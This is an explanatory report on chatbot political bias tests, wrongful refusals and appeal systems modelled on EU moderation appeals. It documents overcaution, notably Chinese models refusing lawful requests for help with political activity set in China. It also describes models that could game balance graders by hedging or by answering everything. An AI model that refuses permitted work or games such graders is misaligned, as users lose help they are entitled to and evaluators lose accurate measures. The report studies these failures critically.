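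OpenAI's October 2025 test grades each reply by itself, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. The grader checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a valid reason. o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107, while GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Unjustified refusals were rare. The models' replies were less balanced on emotionally charged liberal prompts than on charged conservative ones.

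Refusals are only one of five faults in the overall score, so a model could improve overall while refusing more often. Anyone studying refusals needs the refusal score separately.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use show signs of political bias. But most replies have nothing to do with politics, so the share of political replies that show bias is a fairer measure. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's users are similar, 0.01% of all replies would be about 0.2% of the political ones, which is still low.

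Newer Claude models score higher on Anthropic's test. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 scores 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for funny stories with a political message and requests to persuade the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

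*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic gave a 99% even-handedness score for three of its 5.5 models. The site also ran 36 mirror-prompt pairs of its own through two of those models, and a grader from outside Anthropic approved 34 to 36 of the pairs. Thirty-six pairs are too few to confirm the company's figure, because even a perfect score would be consistent with a true rate of about 90%.

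Anthropic tests election requests separately. Mythos 5.1 refused none of 300 acceptable prompts and responded harmlessly to 99.67% of 300 prompts that broke the company's policy. These are excellent results, but zero refusals in 300 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, which could matter a great deal in ordinary use because few election conversations break the policy. In the sample Anthropic took before the midterms, 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting, and about 0.002% broke its election policies, or roughly four in every 1,000 election conversations. At those proportions, if a model refused every request that broke the policy and 1% of the acceptable ones, about 70% of its election refusals would be wrong.

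The number of people affected also depends on the date. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the earlier share. If a model wrongly refused election questions at a constant rate, the share of all conversations affected would also have been about ten times as large on the day people most needed answers.

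### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Paired tests can also guide training. Phan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B, a small Chinese model, on about 1,000 prompts. Half the prompts were meant to make the model more helpful, and half to make its framing more balanced.

A grader scored each reply to the helpfulness prompts from 0 for a refusal or extreme hedging to 5 for a direct, thoughtful answer. For the framing prompts, another model wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer on each topic. The grader then placed the trained model's reply on a scale between the two, and a reply in the middle earned the highest reward. The software multiplied that reward by a second helpfulness score, so a balanced but noncommittal reply earned little.

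The researchers combined the two kinds of training because a model can easily game either one alone. A model rewarded only for balance can hedge everything, and one rewarded only for helpfulness can argue whatever the user wants, even if it treats the two sides differently.

They then tested the trained model on Anthropic's public prompts, which it had not trained on, and on their own set of 1,000 paired requests. GPT-5.5 graded the results, including its own.

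| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic's prompts) | Refusals (Anthropic's prompts) | Similar framing (researchers' prompts) | Helpfulness (researchers' prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 82% | 4% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 98% | 0% | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
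| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Training improved every score in the table. It also raised the small model above much more capable ones, so even-handedness seems to depend more on what developers train for than on general ability.

The table also shows the risk of relying on one test. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90% for even-handedness but only 39.3% for similar framing, because the researchers' test penalizes much subtler differences, such as the choice between "claimed" and "stated." Anthropic had reported 96% for Grok 4, while Grok 4.3 scored 53% here. The model version and the grader both differed, so we can't tell how much Grok changed.

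Instructions alone had less effect than training. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the system prompt Anthropic uses on its website, the model's framing score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The instructions apparently made the model more balanced partly by making it more cautious.

The fall in refusals from 4% to 0% is an improvement only if the model should have answered all those requests. It doesn't show whether the trained model would still refuse to write texts giving voters the wrong election date. Like a bridging reward, the reward for being in the middle is risky on questions with settled answers. However, the researchers say their method leaves consensus positions alone, and they list false balance among the faults their graders look for.

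### The same request in another country

Testers can vary the country as well as the party. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, grouped in sets of three. Requests within a set differed only in the city names and the word for the government, which placed the activity in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place.

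| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set in a foreign democracy | Refused when set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

In one example, Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a user a practical plan for organizing a petition in a Canadian city. When the user asked about Chinese cities, it refused and suggested official channels. General caution about petitions can't explain the difference, because it would have led Kimi to refuse both requests. The fictional places also rule out a general reaction by the models to place names.

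The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to mobilize others, compared with 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. The gap was similar even when the activity supported the government, at 53.7% compared with 23.6%. For comparable activities with no political content, requests to mobilize others were refused only 8 percentage points more often.

The paired requests gave a much clearer result than a comparison of overall refusal rates. Liu and colleagues also found that the gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider for political requests than for other harmful ones, but randomly relabeling which models were Chinese produced a difference at least that large 24% of the time. The difference also disappeared when they left out two of the American models.

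The experiment can't establish that Chinese regulation caused the refusals, since the models also differ in their training data and design. A Chinese company might count some of these refusals as correct, because China's national standard has developers list questions to refuse. Misunderstanding alone doesn't explain the refusals. When three of the models were asked to classify the requests instead of acting on them, they correctly labeled 95.2% of the simple criticisms as not involving organizing. Yet the Chinese models refused 41.7% of such criticisms when users asked for help writing them.

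The form of the refusals depended on the language. When given the same requests in Chinese, the models deflected in 23% of political replies, for instance by redirecting the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. A tester who counted only open refusals would have overestimated how helpful the models were in Chinese.

The English results are more reliable than the Chinese ones. Two AI reviewers coded the replies, and their verdicts closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 480. The researchers had not yet resolved the reviewers' disagreements about the Chinese replies.

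### What a good score can hide

Requests with the same wording are not always equivalent. Organizing a petition is riskier in Beijing than in Washington, which might be why the American models also refused more requests about China. A warning about the risk would usually be better than a refusal, and a model that gave one only for Beijing would not be biased.

Some of the pairs used by Phan and colleagues are questionable for a different reason. One pair matches systemic racism with rugged individualism. Both terms go into the same templates, so the model has to argue that each is good. A model that hesitates only over defending systemic racism isn't necessarily favoring a party. Before running a test, developers should ask people from both sides whether each pair is fair and drop any that either side rejects for a good reason.

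A model can treat political requests equally and still answer them all badly. If it answers every request with the same bland paragraph about respecting different views, a grader who only compares pairs of replies will find nothing wrong. Graders should also score how well each reply does the task on its own.

A model that refuses everything also treats both sides identically. Suppose one model refuses 3% of acceptable liberal requests and 6% of acceptable conservative ones, while another refuses 30% of both. The second has no gap between the sides, but in 1,000 acceptable requests split evenly it makes 300 wrong refusals, compared with 45 for the first. It would refuse even the conservative requests five times as often as the first. Developers should therefore publish the refusal rate for each side as well as the gap.

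The opposite shortcut is to answer everything, which would earn a perfect score unless the test includes some pairs that the model should decline, such as requests for false election dates to send to Democrats and to Republicans.

Most of these tests also stop after one reply, while real users often keep talking. Mythos 5.1 handled nearly all of Anthropic's single-message election prompts correctly, but responded appropriately in only about 90% of longer conversations designed to wear down its limits. Longer conversations could also produce wrong refusals. Phan and colleagues point out that a user may reveal a political opinion while discussing something else, and that this might affect the model's helpfulness only many messages later.

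## Appeals: correcting wrong removals and wrong refusals

Tests can find wrong refusals only on requests that a tester thought to write, while an appeal starts with a real case and a person who believes the decision was wrong. Platforms have handled appeals for years, and since 2024 the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has given their users a formal right to appeal, so a large public record of reversed decisions now exists.

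### The European route

If a platform removes a French user's video about ballots in the trash, the DSA requires it to send the user a statement of reasons explaining the decision and how to challenge it. The user can then complain to the platform. Article 20 of the act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the platform to reverse an unfounded decision without undue delay and to send a reasoned reply.

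If that fails, the user can take the case to an out-of-court dispute body, an organization that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) count eleven of these bodies in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*. All are currently free for users, and the platform pays the fees no matter who wins. The platform must engage in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision. The user can also go to court, which is usually slower and more expensive but can produce a binding ruling.

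Someone who reported a post has the same rights if the platform leaves it up so, unlike most appeal records, the European records contain evidence about both posts wrongly removed and posts wrongly left up.

### What reviewers decided

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, and platforms reversed almost 50 million (30%) of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

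Reversal rates differ widely between companies. Maynard calculates in the blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which is based on the platforms' own reports, that platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online store SHEIN. Many of these cases are unrelated to politics.

In the same six months, users sent only 14,989 disputes to out-of-court bodies, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Reviewers at one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, check whether a platform correctly applied its own policies. Its *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026.

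| What the platform had done | Cases reviewed | Decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removed content | About 590 | 52% |
| Left content up | About 2,160 | 63% |
| Suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All cases | About 2,900 | 59% |

Platforms make mistakes in both directions. Among the cases that reached these reviewers, decisions to leave content up were wrong more often than decisions to remove it.

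The 63% mostly reflects hate speech, which made up two-thirds of the cases where the platform left a post up and had an overturn rate of 70%. The rate for everything else was about 48%. Reviewers usually agreed with the platform on misinformation, the category closest to contested topics. They overturned 31% of 310 decisions to leave alleged misinformation up and none of 12 decisions to remove it. Twelve cases are too few to establish that such removals are usually right, but the overall figure is a poor guide to political posts.

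The table also leaves out most of the Centre's decisions. In 7,378 cases, the platform didn't provide the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. The problem was worst for suspended accounts. Users sent more than 5,000 eligible disputes about these, and platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150.

If we count the defaults, platforms lost 88% of the Centre's cases instead of 59%. This probably helps explain Maynard's finding that platforms lost 85.5% of all out-of-court decisions in late 2025. A default is a reasonable penalty for a platform that won't cooperate, but it isn't evidence of a moderation error, because nobody has examined the post.

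Winning an appeal doesn't guarantee that the platform will act on it, either. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where some of them work. Platforms ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in 64.9% of cases, with a rate near 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. Those figures include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform, so nothing had to change. The share of complainants who got what they wanted was 69% at TikTok and below 7% at Meta.

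Appeals Centre Europe has a similar problem. It issued more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society organizations and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. Its decisions took 65 days on average, which is far too long if the ballot video is about next week's election.

### Why an overturn rate isn't an error rate

Maynard is mistaken to describe the reversal rate as the closest thing the DSA provides to a "self-graded error rate," as a simple example shows.

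Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts. Users appeal 20,000 of the removals (2%), and the platform reverses 8,000 of those (40%) as errors. Nobody has checked the other 980,000 removals, and the total number of errors depends almost entirely on them.

| Share of unappealed removals that are wrong | Errors nobody appealed | Total errors | Share of all removals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
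| 0% | 0 | 8,000 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 9,800 | 17,800 | 1.8% |
| 5% | 49,000 | 57,000 | 5.7% |
| 10% | 98,000 | 106,000 | 10.6% |

The overturn rate is 40% in every row. If 5% of the unappealed removals are wrong, the overturn rate is about seven times the true error rate, so treating it as the error rate makes the platform look much worse than it is. Counting only the 8,000 reversals makes the platform look much better than it is, because they are only 14% of the errors.

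A random audit of unappealed removals can estimate how many were wrong. If reviewers check 2,000 and find 100 errors, the error rate among all unappealed removals is probably between 4% and 6%. The total would then be between about 48,000 and 66,000 errors. The platform should also audit a sample of posts it left up and a sample of rejected appeals, since those decisions could be wrong too.

An experiment on Reddit shows that the overturn rate can easily change even when the original decisions don't. For *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) worked with the moderators of r/pics, a community of more than 29 million users. Over four months, 880 banned users appealed. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to the usual process, in which moderators saw every appeal. The rest first had to complete a form about their past behavior and the community's rules. The median completion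 time was just under five minutes.

Of the 442 banned users randomly assigned to complete a form before moderators saw their appeals, 131 finished it. Moderators granted 42 of those 131 appeals (32%), compared with 48 of the 438 they saw from users who didn't have to complete the form (11%). The form therefore nearly tripled the overturn rate among the appeals moderators saw. Many of these reversals may not have corrected mistakes, since moderators also considered whether users had reflected on their behavior and could forgive someone whose ban was justified.

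The overturn rate also depends on which kinds of posts people appeal. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) describes a newer report from Appeals Centre Europe, covering the year through September 2026. Fraud and scams had become the largest group of eligible disputes. Reviewers found violations in 86% of the scam cases where platforms had left the content up, so a larger share of scam disputes could raise the Centre's overall overturn rate even if platforms handled every type of post as before.

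### Whether appeals seem fair

Appeals might also make people more willing to accept decisions that go against them. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) summarizes research on procedural justice in which people considered a process fairer if it gave them a legitimate way to contest the result.

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment in which people contested unfavorable moderation decisions through different kinds of appeal. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made participants see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

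Atreja and colleagues note an important limitation: the cases were hypothetical, and every appeal failed regardless of what participants wrote. The experiment therefore suggests that people get no comfort from an appeal they are bound to lose, but it doesn't show whether they would value one they could win. Participants also used their appeals to object to automation, inconsistent enforcement and the goals of moderation itself. A reviewer who can only restore one post can't resolve these complaints.

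Small design choices can still affect how people feel about the reporting process. Shim and Jhaver asked 2,936 Americans to flag an inappropriate post using one of 54 versions of a reporting form. Adding a text box raised people's ratings of how fully they could express their objections from 4.94 to 5.67 on a seven-point scale. Detailed guidelines raised ratings of how well they could see how the review worked from 5.15 to 5.44. Promising a human reviewer rather than an automated one made no clear difference.

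Participants gave those ratings without learning what happened to their flags. A text box can evidently make people feel heard even if nobody reads what they type. A developer that wants to know whether its appeals work should count the errors that appeals correct rather than rely on satisfaction surveys.

### Explaining the decision

Many people don't know why a platform acted against them. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators removed their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it happened. Users who had received an explanation or read the community's guidelines were more likely to consider the removal fair.

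Explaining removals may also change how users post later. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analyzed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received explanations had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined 11.8 million Reddit removals with explanations. They found that users were slightly more likely to keep posting without breaking the rules again when the explanation came from a bot rather than a person. Longer explanations were associated with more repeat violations, especially when the original post was harmful or illegal.

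None of these Reddit studies assigned explanations at random, so other differences between communities or users could account for the results. In Zhou and colleagues' study, about 55% of the bots' messages concerned routine account problems, such as an account being too new, compared with 15% of messages from individual moderators. The bots' advantage remained within each type of violation, but even within a type, the bots' cases may have differed from the moderators' cases.

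Compliance also isn't evidence that the original decision was right. If moderators wrongly remove a post about voting and its author never mentions voting again, the author may count as having complied. A chatbot's explanation of a refusal should mainly help the user decide whether to supply more context, look elsewhere or appeal. One or two sentences that name the rule are probably enough.

### What a refused user can do now

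The European route covers platforms' decisions about posts and accounts, but gives users no clear right to challenge a chatbot's refusal to write an article. OpenAI and Anthropic let users rate replies and appeal account suspensions, but neither appears to offer a formal appeal that leads to a review and a decision on a single refusal. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't explain why, so they can look for help elsewhere.

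US federal employees have a somewhat better reporting channel. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Memo M-26-04, 2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to create a process for staff to report outputs from purchased language models that violate either of two principles. The first, "truth-seeking," includes accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality," bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments that the user didn't ask for and can't readily see.

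Vendors must also provide a way for users to send feedback about violations, but a general inbox is enough. The memo doesn't require the vendor to investigate a report, answer it by a deadline or publish the results. It also doesn't address refusals directly. An employee whose chatbot won't summarize research on photo ID laws could reasonably report a failure of truth-seeking, but the agency would have to decide whether a refusal counts as one.

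Agencies do have some leverage. The memo tells them to write contracts that let them end a purchase if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, and they may ask vendors for the results of paired-prompt tests on political topics. But the memo excludes national security systems, does nothing for the general public and will expire in December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it.

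### An appeal for refusals

Developers could build a more useful appeals process for chatbot refusals. Ranking Digital Rights' *G6(b). Process for content moderation appeals*, part of a scorecard for technology companies, calls for prompt notice, reasons, clear deadlines, disclosure of what software and people each do, and published outcomes. All of these would make sense for chatbots, although appeals against refusals also require some steps that appeals against post removals don't.

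A chatbot that declines to write an opinion piece arguing that mail voting invites fraud should say that it is declining and name the rule, such as a ban on targeted political manipulation. If a safety classifier blocked the request, the screen should show that. The developer should treat any reason the chatbot gives as provisional, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with why it refused. For dangerous subjects, the notice may have to stay general so that it doesn't help people evade the safeguard.

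The user would see a button under the refusal labeled "This should have been answered," with a link to the rule and an optional text box. After the user agrees to share the conversation, the button would send it to the developer with the model version and any classifier result. Consent matters because the conversation may reveal the user's politics or health.

The appeal button's purpose has to be obvious. Eder and colleagues report that User Rights received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 of them as inadmissible, about half of those because they fell outside the scope of the law. Complaints that an answer was inaccurate or one-sided should have their own button.

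At User Rights, 35.8% of completed cases ended because the platform reconsidered at the start and reversed its decision. A chatbot service could similarly resolve some appeals within seconds by sending the request to a second model and giving the user the article if it clearly meets the policy. The developer should still record the original refusal as a possible error, because fixing each user's case quickly could hide a fault that affects thousands of users.

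The remaining cases would go to a panel of trained reviewers with different political views. A refusal leaves them no answer to judge, so staff would first collect answers from other models and send the request to the original model several times. To determine what needs fixing, the reviewers would then decide whether the policy allows the request, without seeing the requester's identity or politics.

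| Finding | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| The policy allows the request, but the chatbot refused | Retrains the chatbot |
| The policy allows the request, but a classifier blocked it | Adjusts the classifier |
| The rule is unclear, or reviewers read it differently | Rewrites the rule and publishes the change |
| The policy forbids the request | Keeps the refusal and, if necessary, improves the explanation |

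Reviewers may agree that the policy forbids a request but think it shouldn't. They should refer that objection to the people who write the policy. If the panel overruled the policy instead, the result would depend on who reviewed the case, and the next user with the same request might get a different decision.

After a repair, the developer should add the case to a regression test, a set of past failures that every new version of the model must handle correctly. The test should include several rewordings of the mail-voting request, a matching request to argue for mail voting, and similar requests that the model should still decline, such as versions of the article aimed at frightened elderly voters.

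One good answer isn't enough to pass. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time, it has a 20% chance of answering on the next try without any fix. If the tries are independent, all ten in a set of ten would be answered by luck only about once in ten million sets.

Finally, the user should get a reply with the decision, the reason and, if the appeal succeeded, the article. Simple cases should take days at most. The developer should also publish how many appeals it received, how many succeeded and how many led to a change in the model or the policy. Because Meta rarely follows User Rights' recommendations, an outside auditor should check that the developer made the changes it promised.

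### The errors nobody will appeal

Even in a well-run appeal system, most appeals would come from people who were refused an answer. A user who gets a chatbot to write text messages with the wrong election date has no reason to complain. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, the model made 490 wrong refusals and 10 wrong answers, and users would probably appeal only the refusals. A developer that fixed only the errors users appealed could gradually train the model to answer too often.

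Platforms can partly avoid this because outsiders see the posts. About 39% of the eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe came from people or organizations that wanted a platform to remove content. But a voter who receives a false text message probably can't tell that a chatbot wrote it. Such people should have a way to report the message, but developers will find most wrong answers only by auditing random conversations.

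### Asking again

Users can already reword a refused request, which often works and is much faster than any appeal. A user who adds that the article is for a debate class may be giving the model information it needed.

But rewording the request doesn't correct the error. The developer may never learn that the first refusal was wrong, and the next person who makes the same request will get the same refusal. The user may also have to ask for something weaker, such as a "balanced overview" of mail voting instead of an argument against it.

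Relying on retries also favors people who keep trying. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time and each try is independent, someone who asks once has a 20% chance of an answer, while someone who asks three times has a 49% chance. Users who know how chatbots work, or who write fluently in the model's best language, may do better still, and so may someone who wants the false election messages. An appeal sends the same request to a reviewer, who can uphold the refusal.

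Developers can still learn from users who reword a refused request. If the second attempt succeeds, the refusal is a good candidate for review, as long as the developer has permission to use the conversation. It shouldn't automatically count as a wrong refusal, because the model's mistake may have been answering the second attempt.

### Cost and persistence

The most obvious objection to reviewing appeals this way is the expense. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000,000 refusals a month and users appeal 2% of them. If three reviewers spend five minutes each on every appeal, the 20,000 appeals will take 5,000 hours, the full-time work of about 31 people. A large developer could afford that, but a small one might not, and the number of reviewers needed would rise if more users appealed.

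Volunteer moderators have even less capacity to review appeals. Reddit's moderators permanently banned more than 4.9 million users in 2021, and Atreja and colleagues calculate that if only 5% of those users appealed, moderators would have roughly 250,000 cases to review.

Charging the company for each appeal creates other problems. Sullivan and colleagues argue that Europe's fee structure encourages dispute bodies to handle as many cases as possible, when it was supposed to encourage good decisions. A body that earns a fee whichever side wins does have a reason to want more cases, but that doesn't prove its decisions are worse. Sullivan and colleagues call for empirical research on the question.

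Platforms can also reduce the load by punishing people who appeal too much. Maynard counts 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in late 2025, about 1.52 million of them at YouTube. Some of those users were surely abusing the system. But YouTube itself decided which complaints about its decisions were unfounded, so a user with a good case might reasonably be afraid to appeal.

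A short form is a gentler way to discourage frivolous appeals. In the r/pics experiment, the form cut the appeals moderators had to review by 70%, and people whose first message looked promising were more likely to finish it. Moderators granted nearly as many appeals as before, but the experiment was too small to show whether the form deterred people with good cases. The results are consistent with anything from a gain of about 2.5 percentage points in successful appeals to a loss of about 5.5 points, half of the original 11%. About two-thirds of the people whose first messages were not toxic also gave up. For a chatbot, a single button with an optional comment seems safer, because someone who wanted a quick answer may not spend five minutes appealing a refusal.

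Developers can save more of reviewers' time by grouping similar appeals. If the 20,000 monthly appeals fall into 500 groups, reviewers could check ten from each group, or 5,000 in all. That would take 1,250 hours, or about eight full-time reviewers. They would miss some unusual cases, but a correction to the model could help everyone with a similar case, including people who never appealed.

Grouping can also limit the influence of persistent users, who otherwise determine which errors the developer notices. Three organizations supplied more than a third of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed, and they were often right. One of them, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed disputes, most of which involved hate speech in Slovak. Its appeals helped expose a weakness that an average across languages would have hidden. But communities without such an organization may have equally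 serious problems.

The number of appeals is therefore a poor way to set priorities. If five people file 500 appeals in total about refusals on gun control and 20 people file one each about refusals on voting rules, the gun control refusals may look 25 times as important. If a random audit finds that the voting refusals affect ten times as many users, the developer should fix those first.
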